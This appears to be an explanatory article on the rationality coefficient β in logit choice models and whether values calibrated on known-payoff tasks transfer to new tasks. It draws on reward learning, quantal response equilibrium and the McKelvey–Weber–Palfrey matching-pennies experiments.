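# Whether rationality parameters estimated on known-payoff tasks transfer to new tasks

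## The rationality coefficient and why known payoffs are needed to measure it

The rationality coefficient, usually written β (beta), is a number in statistical models of choice that sets how reliably a person picks the better options. When β is zero, the person picks at random. As β grows, the person picks the best option more often, and mistakes that lose a lot of payoff become rare sooner than mistakes that lose little. Economists who study games call the same number precision and write it λ (lambda).

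The coefficient matters in reward learning, where a machine learning system uses people's choices to infer a reward function, a score for how much they want each possible outcome. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as learning from human feedback instead of from a reward that engineers wrote by hand. People choose inconsistently, so such a system needs an assumption about how often they pick the worse option. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that much of the field sets β to 1 or some other convenient constant. They instead estimated β on a calibration task with known payoffs, then reused the estimate on a target task with unknown rewards. The reuse works only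 if β transfers, meaning that a coefficient estimated on one task correctly describes choices on another.

### The logit choice rule

The idea is older than machine learning. The mathematical psychologists Thurstone and Luce, writing in 1927 and 1959, started from experiments in which people compared two lights or two sounds. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, recount that the answers followed the difference in intensity, with some randomness when the difference was small. The logit choice rule (also called Boltzmann rationality) carries this over to payoffs. For two options A and B with rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability of choosing A is

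P(A) = exp(β·r(A)) / [exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β·Δ)], where Δ = r(A) − r(B).

The exponential function, exp, turns any reward, even a negative one, into a positive weight. A's probability is its share of the total weight. The second form of the equation shows that the rewards affect this probability only through their gap Δ, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. With more than two options, the numerator stays the same and the denominator is the sum of all the options' weights. If A's reward is 5 higher than B's, a coefficient of 0.2 gives A a probability of 73%, while a coefficient of 2 makes the choice of A almost certain.

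*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one reason for using the logit rule rather than another S-shaped curve. If a person is content to come within some distance of the best available reward on average, the logit rule is the most random way of choosing that meets this standard, so it builds in the fewest further assumptions. A laxer standard corresponds to a lower β.

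### What choices reveal, and what they leave open

In the logit rule β never appears without a reward beside it. Suppose a person picks A over B 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, and taking logarithms of both sides of the rule gives

β·Δ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

If the researcher knows that A pays exactly 1 more than B, then β is 1.39. If the researcher does not know the gap, a β of 1.39 with a gap of 1 fits the choices exactly as well as a β of 0.139 with a gap of 10. Collecting more choices does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the 80% choice rate more precise. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) note in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* that a highly rational player in a low-stakes game is indistinguishable from a highly irrational player in a high-stakes one.

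The problem remains in more elaborate models. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the amount of noise vary between responses, and proves that multiplying all the rewards and all the noise by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged.

One common solution is to fix the scale of the rewards by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which learns a person's weights on several reward components, requires the weights to add up to one, which gives β a unique value. But that value depends on the convention. Virk and colleagues work with the temperature, 1/β, and show that if the assumed scale of the rewards is five times too large, the estimated temperature is also five times too large. The relative sizes of the rewards are correct either way. A known payoff ties the scale to a quantity outside the choice data, which a convention cannot do.

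A researcher can estimate β without knowing the whole payoff. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), each participant's utility is a payment the planner knows minus a cost the planner doesn't know. The choice formula therefore multiplies a known difference in payments by β. If the planner varies the payments while the costs stay fixed, the rate at which choices respond to money gives β.

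Habit can also look like rationality. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds a default to each comparison, a pull towards one option that is unrelated to its reward, and proves that for any rewards and any coefficients, some set of defaults reproduces the data. Known payoffs help, but a single payoff gap is not enough. Someone who presses the left-hand button 80% of the time, whatever it pays, has a β of zero, but would appear to have a β of 1.39 in an experiment where that button always paid 1 more. Varying the gap, and including trials where it is zero or reversed, separates the default from β. Under the logit rule, the log odds rise linearly with the gap. The slope is β, and a default shows up as uneven odds when the gap is zero.

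Even a clean calibration leaves some statistical error. If the 80% comes from 100 choices at a gap of 1, the 95% interval for β runs from about 0.9 to 1.9.

### The errors behind β, and its units

The logit rule can also be derived by supposing that a person perceives each payoff with a random error and takes whichever option looks better. Goeree and colleagues write the error as ε/λ, where ε is a random draw from a fixed distribution, so the coefficient λ is inversely proportional to the spread of the errors. If the draws are independent and follow the double-exponential distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the logit rule. With two options, the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of about 1.81/β, so at a β of 1.39 a person's perception of a 1-unit payoff gap is typically off by about 1.3 units.

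These errors need not be mistakes. Goeree and colleagues note that economists more often attribute them to influences on the choice that the researcher cannot observe. Such influences may be few in a simple paid task, but a choice about a home or a medical treatment involves many. Nothing in the formula implies that errors with such different causes should have the same spread, so researchers should be careful about reusing a coefficient estimated on one task for another.

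β·Δ goes into an exponential, so it must be a pure number, and β must have units of one over payoff. A β of 1.39 with payoffs in dollars is the same as a β of 0.0139 with payoffs in cents. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, prove that if all payoffs in a game are multiplied by a constant, dividing λ by that constant gives the same behaviour. A coefficient therefore can't be interpreted without its payoff unit. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, describes how the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey handled this when they compared several older experiments. They converted all payoffs into 1982 US cents. In one experiment the two players had different exchange rates, so they multiplied one player's payoffs by 0.2785 and the other's by 1.1141 before estimating a common λ.

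Paying people a hundred times as much changes the stakes, whereas converting dollars to cents changes only the units, although the algebra looks alike. Keeping β at 1.39 per dollar while the payoff gap grows from $1 to $100 assumes that errors stay the same size in dollars, and so predicts almost no mistakes. This is a case of the invariance assumption, which holds that the distribution of choice errors stays the same when the payoffs or the game change. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, remark that a rule that responds to the payoff scale makes sense if people play differently when more is at stake. Experiments are needed to determine whether they do, and by how much.

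### Paying people so that the payoff is known

A calibration task needs payoffs that the researcher knows and the participant cares about. The usual method is induced value, in which the experimenter gives an otherwise worthless outcome a value by promising money for it. *Experimental economics*, by the economist Vernon Smith (1976), set out this method as a theory. In a typical market experiment, a buyer receives a table listing how much the experimenter will pay for each unit of an abstract commodity that the buyer acquires. The buyer keeps the difference between that amount and the purchase price. The experimenter knows the buyer's demand curve because the table determines it.

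Smith's central condition is nonsatiation. Given a costless choice between two alternatives that differ only in how much money they yield, a person always takes the one that yields more. *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980) lists reasons this condition can fail. Thinking, calculating and trading take effort. Some people enjoy winning for its own sake, though this isn't a problem as long as they enjoy larger winnings more. Some care what the other participants earn, out of fairness or envy. Experimenters respond by making the rewards large relative to the complexity of the task, by paying a small commission on each trade (5 cents in two of the experiments that Smith reports), and by telling participants only their own payoffs.

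Smith concedes that control is never complete. Payment fixes the gross value of an outcome, but its net value is unknown because nobody observes how much the participant dislikes the effort involved. This can bias estimates of β. Suppose A pays $1 more than B but takes enough extra attention that the participant would pay 50 cents to avoid it. The true gap is then $0.50, and someone who chooses A 80% of the time has a β of 2.77 per dollar. A researcher who uses the $1 gap in payment would report 1.39.

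Calibration also requires a stronger assumption than induced value theory does. Smith needs only that people prefer more money to less, because the buyer's best quantity is then the same whatever the shape of their utility for money. The logit rule depends on the size of the difference in utility between options, and an extra dollar may not add the same utility at every amount. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of money, and they choose $2 over $1 80% of the time. The same coefficient, measured per unit of utility, implies that they choose $101 over $100 only 54% of the time, whereas a researcher who treats dollars as utility would again predict 80%. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, met a related problem in laboratory games and estimated risk aversion together with the noise. The combined model fitted well, and the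 risk-aversion estimates were stable across the games. Knowing the money payoffs is therefore a good start towards knowing the utilities, and a researcher can estimate the rest.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Much of the evidence on whether the coefficient holds across tasks comes from games, where an action's payoff depends on what other people do. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) extended the logit rule to this setting. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a state of a game in which every player chooses noisily, favouring better actions, given how the others actually play. We can find one by guessing how the other player behaves and working out the expected payoff of each action against that behaviour. Putting those payoffs into the logit rule, with λ in place of β, gives choice probabilities. If they match the guess, the game is in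 equilibrium; if not, we try another guess.

An example game from Goeree and colleagues shows the steps. Two players each choose between D1 and D2. If they choose differently, the one who chose D2 gets 6 and the one who chose D1 gets 2; if they choose the same, both get nothing. If p is the probability that the other player picks D1, then D1 has an expected payoff of 2(1 − p) and D2 has one of 6p, so D1's payoff minus D2's is 2 − 8p. With λ at 0.4, a guess of 0.5 for p makes this difference −2, and the logit rule then gives D1 a probability of 0.31, which does not match the guess. A guess of 0.39 gives back 0.39, so that is the equilibrium. Perfectly rational players would choose D1 with probability 0.25, and participants in the laboratory chose it 37% of the time.

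So the payoff table alone doesn't determine the payoff gap, which also depends on what the player expects the others to do. QRE assumes that these expectations are correct. Researchers can apply this assumption in two ways, and Bland and Turocy show that the two can give very different estimates of λ. They re-analysed an experiment on matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In the last four rounds, the players' choice frequencies were close to those of perfect play. The first method searches for the equilibrium that best fits these frequencies, and it gives an infinite λ. The second takes the observed frequencies as the players' expectations. By that measure, both players chose their worse action more than half the time, and the estimate of λ is zero. This is an extreme case, since the two methods agreed closely on the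 middle rounds, but two λ values are comparable only if researchers estimated them in the same way.

Small samples also make estimates of λ noisy. Turocy simulated 100 experiments on the same game, each with 50 plays and a true λ of 1.5. The estimates from the equilibrium search averaged 1.5, but individual ones ranged from 0 to 5.2. Two small experiments can therefore yield very different coefficients for players who are equally precise.

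### Three meanings of transfer

Goeree and colleagues plot the equilibrium of a second game, a prisoner's dilemma, using the same λ of 0.4, and it is also close to the observed behaviour. They add that there is "no a priori reason" to expect this with different subjects and payment procedures. Smith similarly argues that laboratory findings in general should hold elsewhere under similar conditions, but that only evidence from other settings can show how robust they are. The evidence needed for β depends on which claim is being tested.

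The strongest claim is that β has the same value on both tasks, so if it is 1.39 per dollar on the calibration task, it is also 1.39 per dollar on the target task. This requires a common payoff unit as well as the invariance assumption. A system relies on this claim when it uses a calibrated β in a new problem.

A weaker claim is that people's ranking transfers, so that whoever was noisier on the calibration task is also noisier on the target task. If everyone's β halved, the ranking would stay the same, and a system could still use it to decide whose judgements to weight more heavily. The system may not even need a calibration task for this. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that when several annotators judge the same set of comparisons, their choices determine all the coefficients up to one shared factor, so the ratios between annotators can be recovered without knowing the rewards.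 The ranking can also change from one task to the next while the average β stays the same.

Transfer can also mean that predictions on the new task are good enough. Wright and Leyton-Brown judge models of play this way, fitting the parameters on one part of the data and scoring the predictions on the rest. This test is useful but can miss large errors in β. Suppose the true β on the target task is half the calibrated 1.39. At a reward gap of 0.1, the calibrated value predicts that people choose the better option 53.5% of the time, while the true figure is 51.7%, a difference that few experiments would detect. Reward learning, however, infers rewards from choices. If people choose an option 80% of the time, the calibrated β implies a reward gap of 1 when the real gap is 2, and the inferred gap is off by the same factor of two at every gap size. A coefficient can therefore pass a prediction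 test and still give badly wrong estimates of the size of the rewards.

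## How a calibration phase works in reward learning

Ghosal and colleagues developed the procedure so that a robot could learn from several kinds of human feedback at once. A person can show the robot what to do, choose between two things it did, or stop it partway. Showing is often harder than choosing, so the same person may make far more mistakes when showing, and a single default β would then be wrong for at least one kind of feedback. The researchers therefore measured β separately for each kind, after telling the person what reward to pursue.

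### From a known reward to an unknown one

The main experiments use a gridworld, a simulated board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The board has 10 by 10 squares in four colours, with a goal in the bottom-right corner. A reward function gives each colour a value, which the agent earns whenever it lands on a square of that colour.

To calibrate, the researcher chooses a reward function, for example 0.6 for blue, −0.8 for red and 0 for the other two colours, and tells the person what it is. The person then gives feedback as if these values were their own. The researcher can calculate the reward of every path, so β is the only unknown in the logit rule. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the β under which the person's feedback is most probable. In the simulations, Ghosal and colleagues used four random calibration rewards with five queries each, for 20 pieces of feedback in total.

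In the target task, the learning system holds β at the fitted value and asks five questions about a reward function it has no access to. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of 1,000 candidate reward functions, given the answers. Its estimate is the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities.

The method covers all three kinds of feedback because Ghosal and colleagues treat each one as a choice among options with known values. In a comparison, the person chooses between two trajectories, or paths across the board, each worth the sum of the rewards along it. In an emergency stop, the person sees the path the agent plans to take and picks the step at which it should halt. Each possible stopping point is worth the reward collected up to then. In a demonstration, the person steers the agent, and every move is a separate choice. A move is worth its immediate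 reward plus the value of the position it leads to, assuming the person's later moves will also be noisy.

For comparisons, the fit takes little arithmetic. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two trajectories in comparison i and cᵢ is the one the person chose, the logarithm of the probability of all the choices is

L(β) = Σᵢ [ β·r(cᵢ) − ln( exp(β·r(aᵢ)) + exp(β·r(bᵢ)) ) ].

The likelihood of the person's choices is highest at the β where its slope is zero. At that β, the total reward that the logit rule predicts equals the total reward of the trajectories the person chose. Suppose there are 20 comparisons, the better trajectory is always worth 1 and the worse one 0, and the person gets 16 right. Their choices are worth 16 in total. The rule predicts a total of 20/(1 + exp(−β)), which equals 16 when β is 1.39, the same value as before for 80% correct.

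For a given set of comparisons, the estimated rationality parameter β depends only on the total reward of the options the person chose. Someone who makes random mistakes gets the same β as someone who always misjudges green tiles, as long as their totals match. If green tiles matter more in the target task, the person who misjudges them will make more mistakes than the calibrated β predicts.

When the simulated people followed the logit rule, the system with a fitted β inferred rewards about as well as one given the true β. When the feedback was very noisy, it did much better than a system using the default β of 1, because the true β was then lower than 1. Ghosal and colleagues say they chose this procedure for its simplicity rather than for practical use.

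### The user study

Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method on seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. For each reward function, the researchers fitted β to the feedback on the other four, then used that β to infer the one left out. This gave five tests per person, or 35 in all.

The researchers made the demonstrations hard on purpose. Participants steered with the arrow keys while the board advanced six steps per second, and if they pressed nothing, the agent kept sliding in its last direction. They had unlimited time for comparisons, and saw both paths drawn on the board with a count of the steps each path spent on each colour. The tile values were also on the screen, so a careful participant could calculate each path's total value by multiplying and adding.

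Fitting β to the demonstrations improved reward inference over the default of 1 (p = 0.02). Fitting it to comparisons made no significant difference (p = 0.34), and Ghosal and colleagues note that participants were close to perfect at these. The improvement was clearest when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). It then uses β both to predict which query will be most informative and to interpret the answer. A system that assumes the same β for both kinds of feedback can't account for the participants' comparisons being much more reliable than their demonstrations.

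With only seven people, this is weak evidence about people in general, and five tests on the same person are not independent observations. Everyone also gave all their demonstrations first, so practice may explain part of the difference between demonstrations and comparisons.

The more important limit for transfer is that only the reward function changed between the calibration and target tasks. The environment and interface were the same, including the board, colours, controls and time pressure. The size of the rewards was also constant, because Ghosal and colleagues scaled each reward function so that its four values, taken as a vector, had length 1. The target therefore never had higher stakes than the calibration. Because the candidate reward functions all had length 1 too, the system was given the scale of the unknown reward and needed to infer only the relative values of the colours.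 A household robot that learns its owner's preferences would face a different task, probably a different interface, and rewards of unknown size.

The rewards were also not the participants' own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes they can "incept" a reward function into a person's head and then ask for feedback on it. The study made this easier by keeping the tile values on the screen and showing a running score during demonstrations, but the score didn't affect pay. Participants earned $20 an hour with a minimum of $15, and the total of $105 for seven people averages $15 each. The tile values were therefore instructions, not induced values. Someone who cares little about an imaginary score may choose carelessly during calibration and carefully later, when the outcome matters to them, so their calibrated β would be too low for the target task.

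### How β varies across reward functions

A direct test of transfer is to fit β separately for many reward functions and see how much it varies. Ghosal and colleagues did this with simulated people who had systematic biases. They calculated the best-fitting β from each simulated person's exact choice probabilities, so none of the variation came from sampling error.

β was nearly constant across reward functions for short-sighted choosers, who give too little weight to future rewards, but varied much more for optimistic choosers, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. This may be because a short-sighted chooser discounts the future at the same rate whatever the tiles are worth, while an optimistic chooser inflates the probability of each outcome according to its value. Changing the reward function therefore also changes how distorted an optimistic chooser's beliefs are, so a β measured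 on one reward function reflects a distortion that is partly specific to that function.

The reward estimates followed a similar pattern, improving with a fitted β for short-sighted demonstrations but not for optimistic ones. Fitting β also helped with demonstrations from a third type of chooser, who attends mainly to the most intense moment of an experience. Ghosal and colleagues measured success by regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward would, and 1 if that behaviour is no better than random moves. For a simulated person who was both short-sighted and drawn to intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases.

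For extremely short-sighted choosers, the system with a fitted β did worse than one with the exact model, even though β hardly varied across rewards and the logit rule matched their behaviour closely. Many different reward functions explained this behaviour about equally well, so the system could not identify the true one. A stable β is useful evidence for transfer, but recovering the reward also requires that different rewards lead to visibly different choices.

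### How precisely 20 choices measure β

In practice, a calibration has few choices to work with. For n comparisons with the same reward gap Δ, of which the person gets a share p right, the standard error of β is approximately

1 / [Δ·√(n·p·(1 − p))].

If a person chooses correctly in 80% of 20 comparisons with a payoff gap of 1, the estimated β is 1.39, with a standard error of 1/√3.2, or 0.56. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from roughly 0.3 to 2.5. The person would pick the better option 57% of the time at the lower end and 92% at the upper end. Estimating β to within 20% with the same confidence would take about 310 comparisons.

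The precision of the estimate also depends on the gap. The researcher learns almost nothing about β from 20 answers if the gap is 0.1, or if it is so large that nobody makes mistakes. The most informative gap is about 2.4/β, at which people are right 92% of the time. For a β of 1.39, this gap is 1.7, and 20 comparisons then give a narrower interval of about 0.5 to 2.3. The researcher doesn't know β in advance, so a sensible calibration uses a range of gaps or adjusts them as the answers come in.

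A separate problem arises when a person makes no mistakes, because a higher β then always fits better and the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. Someone who is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of answering 20 comparisons without a mistake. This can happen with data like the near-perfect comparisons in the user study. A prior or an upper limit on β keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends largely on the researcher's assumption.

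Demonstrations contain more data, because each one in the user study had up to 25 moves. The moves are not fully independent, since a participant who misreads the tile values at the start may go wrong on many of them. Ghosal and colleagues report an average error in β of only 0.05 to 0.06 in their simulations. One likely reason is that rewards add up along a path, so the rewards of whole trajectories can differ by well over 1, which makes each answer more informative about a low β.

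More feedback on the target task doesn't make up for a poor calibration. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* splits the error in an inferred reward into two parts. The first comes from having few comparisons on the unknown reward and shrinks with more of them. The second is proportional to the error in β divided by the estimated β, and only a better estimate of β reduces it.

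### Earlier methods that learn the direction of errors

A single coefficient measures how much reward a person loses through mistakes, but not what kinds of mistakes they make. Two projects that predate Ghosal and colleagues' work used tasks with known answers to learn the kinds of mistakes as well.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. With a model that has only random noise, we can't determine whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the person's whole planning method, or how they get from a reward to a course of action. They trained a neural network on tasks with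 known rewards until it reproduced a simulated person's behaviour. They then froze the network and searched for the rewards that would make it produce the behaviour seen on other tasks. These are the same two steps as in Ghosal and colleagues' calibration, with a neural network in place of β.

Training the network takes far more data than estimating a single coefficient. In 14-by-14 gridworlds, Shah and colleagues trained it on 7,000 of a simulated person's plans with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. For each of 12 simulated people, most of them biased, they measured the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would collect by following the inferred reward. The network trained on known rewards averaged 89.5%, compared with 79.7% for a network trained on the assumption of logit noise and 67.0% for one trained on the assumption of perfect choice.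 But for a person who was both noisy and overconfident about where their moves would lead, it reached only 79%, while the network that assumed logit noise reached 84%.

Two further results limit the case for this kind of calibration. A version without known rewards, which started by assuming that people plan almost perfectly, still averaged 86.4%. The neural network also introduced error of its own, reaching 86.9% when it learned from a perfect planner, while an exact planning formula reached 98.1%. Shah and colleagues also call it a strong assumption that a person plans the same way on both sets of tasks. They find it reasonable for variations of one task, but expect people's biases to differ across different tasks because people use rules of thumb specific to each.

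In *MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues, 2022), human participants taught a simulated car to drive to a large orange ball without hitting obstacles. For calibration, they watched recordings of the car driving, some of them unsuccessful, and turned a steering wheel to show what the car should have done at each moment. A path-planning program supplied the correct wheel angles. A neural network used the differences between the participants' angles and the correct ones to learn a short numerical description of each person's style, which reflected whether they turned the wheel too far or too little and whether they reacted early or late. The system then used this description to correct the person's steering on a new task.

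Schrum and colleagues' network can work better than fitting β when a person consistently oversteers. In a logit model, the extra turn lowers β, so the system gives less weight to all of that person's steering. The network can subtract the extra turn and keep the information in the steering.

Their network learned from 76 people, and another 42 took part in the test. Correction brought the test participants' steering in the calibration tasks 37.6% closer to the correct angles. In the new task, cars trained on corrected steering reached the ball 2.1 times as often as cars trained on the same kind of feedback without correction, and 2.6 times as often as cars that copied the person's driving. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) reported an earlier pilot with 34 people, which found a 63% improvement on a calibration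 task held out from training.

This is better evidence of transfer than the gridworld study offers, and Ghosal and colleagues cite it as a case where calibration worked. Some of the improvement may have come from correcting errors that everyone makes, since neither comparison method applied one average correction to all participants. But people who reacted late gained more from the correction (correlation 0.36), which suggests that personal styles carried over as well. However, the new task used the same wheel and goal as the calibration tasks. The pilot paper also points out that the method assumes one correct solution, whereas one driver may want the fastest route and another the scenic one. Schrum and colleagues therefore tested whether errors transfer when the goal is known, but reward learning requires transfer when the goal is unknown. They also assumed that a person's style stays constant,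 which they doubt is true over longer periods.

### What later work does with β

Soon after Ghosal and colleagues' work, *RLHF-Blender* (2023) presented an interface for collecting many kinds of human feedback and proposed using it to compare those kinds across user groups, tasks and stages of training. The results could guide later estimates of β. Research since then has mostly taken other directions.

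Some recent work still sets β by hand. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses β for the amount of noise in simulated feedback, so a higher β there means less reliable feedback, and calls for studies with people to find appropriate values. *MAVRL* (2026) also simulates several feedback types, with separate rationality settings for demonstrations and preferences. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes β in its formulas but assumes an expert teacher with an infinite β. Every answer then rules out all the reward functions that disagree with it, so β needs no calibration. Ghosal's co-author Daniel Brown is also an author of that paper.

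Other methods estimate β from the target data. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) learns the rewards and each worker's β together from the same comparisons, without a calibration task. It restricts β to between −1 and 1, where 1 stands for a perfect worker, 0 for one who answers at random, and −1 for one who tends to pick the worse option. The limit of 1 is another convention that sets the scale of the rewards, and even a worker with a β of 1 sometimes picks the option with the lower reward.

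Several recent methods let β vary from one question to the next. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate how likely an answer is to reflect a cognitive bias, and set β for that answer between 0 and 1 accordingly. They trained models on simulated labels, three quarters of which favoured the biased answer. On the larger of their two datasets, the resulting model answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for models trained with a fixed β. No positive constant β could describe these labels, because under the logit rule someone who picks the worse option three times out of four has a negative β. In this method, β is a weight the system places on each answer rather than a measure of a stable trait of the person.

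Horter and colleagues use examples with known correct answers to choose the cut-off and steepness of their formula, and they warn that the best settings may differ between datasets and groups of annotators. They did find some transfer. A model trained on their smaller dataset correctly answered 44.3% of the larger dataset's questions on anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information, compared with 37.7% for the untrained model.

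In robotics, β has become a list of numbers, one for each feature of the task. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that sets these numbers before each question, based on which features it expects the person to attend to. A value of zero means that the person ignores that feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses one set of values for a person's initial demonstrations and another for those the robot later requests, because people attend to different things in each. The paper tunes the values on simulated feedback, so how well they fit real people depends on how realistic the simulation is. Both methods assume that a person's reliability changes with the question, even within a single task, so neither uses a single β per person.

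Borrowing a published value of β takes the least effort. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) uses laboratory estimates of 4 to 16, which apply when payoffs run from 0 to 1. Users in its model typically have about $0.005 at stake, so it divides the estimates by 0.005 to get 800 to 3,200 per dollar, and settles on 1,000. This assumes that people's errors shrink in proportion to the stakes. With the converted range, a user choosing between $0.005 and nothing picks the money at least 98% of the time. If instead the laboratory payoffs ran from $0 to $1 and errors stay the same size in dollars, β is still 4 to 16 per dollar, and the same user picks the money at most 52% of the time.

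## What happens to the coefficient when the stakes change

Whether that user picks the money 98% or 52% of the time depends on how people's errors respond to the stakes. If β is fixed, errors should become rarer as the stakes rise. Suppose someone picks the better of two options 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. If we multiply both payoffs by four, the gap between them also grows fourfold, and the logit rule raises the odds to the fourth power, or 256 to 1. That person should then choose the better option 99.6% of the time. Someone who starts at 60% should reach 84%.

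At the other extreme, people might choose exactly as they did before, which would require β to fall to a quarter of its old value. We can call such choices scale-free. To describe the cases in between, suppose that β shrinks by a factor of k^α when payoffs grow by a factor of k. β stays fixed if α is 0, and choices are scale-free if α is 1. If α is 1 but a system holds β fixed while payoffs grow fourfold, the reward gaps it infers are a quarter of their true size.

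### Four versions of matching pennies

In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior*, McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999) tested this prediction with four versions of matching pennies. One player picks a row, U or D, and the other picks a column, L or R. The row player wins if the choices are (U, L) or (D, R), and the column player wins otherwise. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

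| Game | U and L | U and R | D and L | D and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 9, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 1, 0 |
| C | 36, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |
| D | 4, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Game B is game A with the column player's payoffs multiplied by four, and game C multiplies both players' payoffs by four. Game D changes the structure by lowering only the row player's largest prize. A payoff unit was worth ten cents, so the largest prize in a round was 90 cents in game A and $3.60 in game C. Each of the eight sessions had 12 people, and people played a game for 50 rounds.

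Perfectly rational players would play games A, B and C the same way, with the row player choosing U half the time and the column player choosing L 10% of the time. U and D would then both earn the row player 0.9 on average (9 × 0.1 for U and 1 × 0.9 for D). Multiplying the row player's payoffs by four keeps these averages equal. In game D, the two choices earn the same average when the column player chooses L 20% of the time.

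Noisy players should move closer to these rational frequencies as the stakes rise. Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, re-analysed the data and fitted a λ of 5.41 to game A. We can use this value to solve for the quantal response equilibrium in each of the other games, as a system with a calibrated coefficient would. The table compares these predictions with what people did. The last column gives the λ Friedman fitted to each game separately.

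| Game | Observed U | Observed L | Predicted U at λ = 5.41 | Predicted L at λ = 5.41 | λ fitted to this game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 24% | 69% | 11% | 5.41 |
| B | 63% | 24% | 55% | 10% | 0.76 |
| C | 59% | 26% | 55% | 10% | 2.01 |
| D | 55% | 33% | 62% | 22% | 7.30 |

People played games A, B and C in nearly the same way. Friedman compared each pair of these games and found no significant difference, with p-values from 0.38 to 0.95. The tests don't treat one person's 50 choices as independent observations. QRE clearly predicts the direction of five differences in behaviour between these games, but four went the other way and the fifth was tiny (p = 0.41).

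These tests have limited power, though. Between games A and C, a λ of 5.41 predicts a 14-point drop in how often the row player chooses U. The actual drop was 5 points, with a standard error of about 5.5, so the prediction is off by only about 1.6 standard errors. The comparison of A with B is stronger evidence, because the model again predicts a 14-point drop but the actual drop was 1.3 points, a difference of more than two standard errors. The frequencies of L are weak evidence at this λ, since the model predicts that they hardly change.

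### How far the fitted λ fell

Scale-free play would lower λ from 5.41 in game A to 1.35 in game C. The fitted value in game C is 2.01, which corresponds to an α of about 0.7. By this measure, the lower λ cancels most of the increase in stakes. A system that kept the λ from game A would infer payoff gaps in game C that are too small by a factor of 2.7. If it assumed scale-free play instead, it would infer gaps about 1.5 times too large.

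People played game B almost exactly as they played game A, yet the fitted λ is seven times lower in game B. This happens because the model gives both players the same λ, while game B raises only the column player's payoffs. If the column player's λ fell to a quarter and the row player's stayed the same, the model would predict identical play in both games. A single λ can't do this, so the fitted value is a compromise. It partly reflects the requirement that both players share one λ, so it isn't a direct measure of how careful people were.

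Friedman fitted one λ to all four games and estimated it at 4.50. This value overstates people's sensitivity to payoffs in game C and understates it in game A. A likelihood ratio test rejects the common λ (p < 0.001). The test exaggerates the evidence because it treats every choice as independent, but the conclusion holds even after Friedman discards a large part of the data.

When McKelvey and colleagues let λ differ between people, the theory fitted significantly better. An example shows why this may be. Suppose half of a group chooses at random and the other half has a β of 10. The group picks the better option 75% of the time whether the payoff gap is 1 or 4, because the careful half can hardly improve and the random half doesn't respond to payoffs.

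But a researcher who sees this group's 75% rate can't tell whether the gap is 1 or 4. The rate changes substantially only at small gaps, falling to 62% at a gap of 0.1. Differences between people can therefore hide the effect of higher stakes, but only where the group's choices also barely depend on how much better one option is.

### Estimating λ separately for each role

Game B raises only one player's payoffs, so a separate λ for each role would help. We can calculate each λ from the frequencies in the table if we assume that players correctly expected how often the other side made each choice, cared only about their own money, and had the same λ as everyone else in their role.

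In game A, column players chose L 24.1% of the time, so U is worth 9 × 0.241 = 2.17 to the row player and D is worth 0.76, a gap of 1.41. Row players chose U 64.3% of the time, a log odds of 0.59, so their λ is 0.59/1.41 = 0.42. Column players had a gap of only 0.29 in favour of R and chose R 75.9% of the time, so their λ is 4.0. The same calculation for the other games gives the following values.

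| Game | Row player's λ | Column player's λ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 4.0 |
| B | 0.37 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.06 | 1.4 |
| D | 0.31 | 7.2 |

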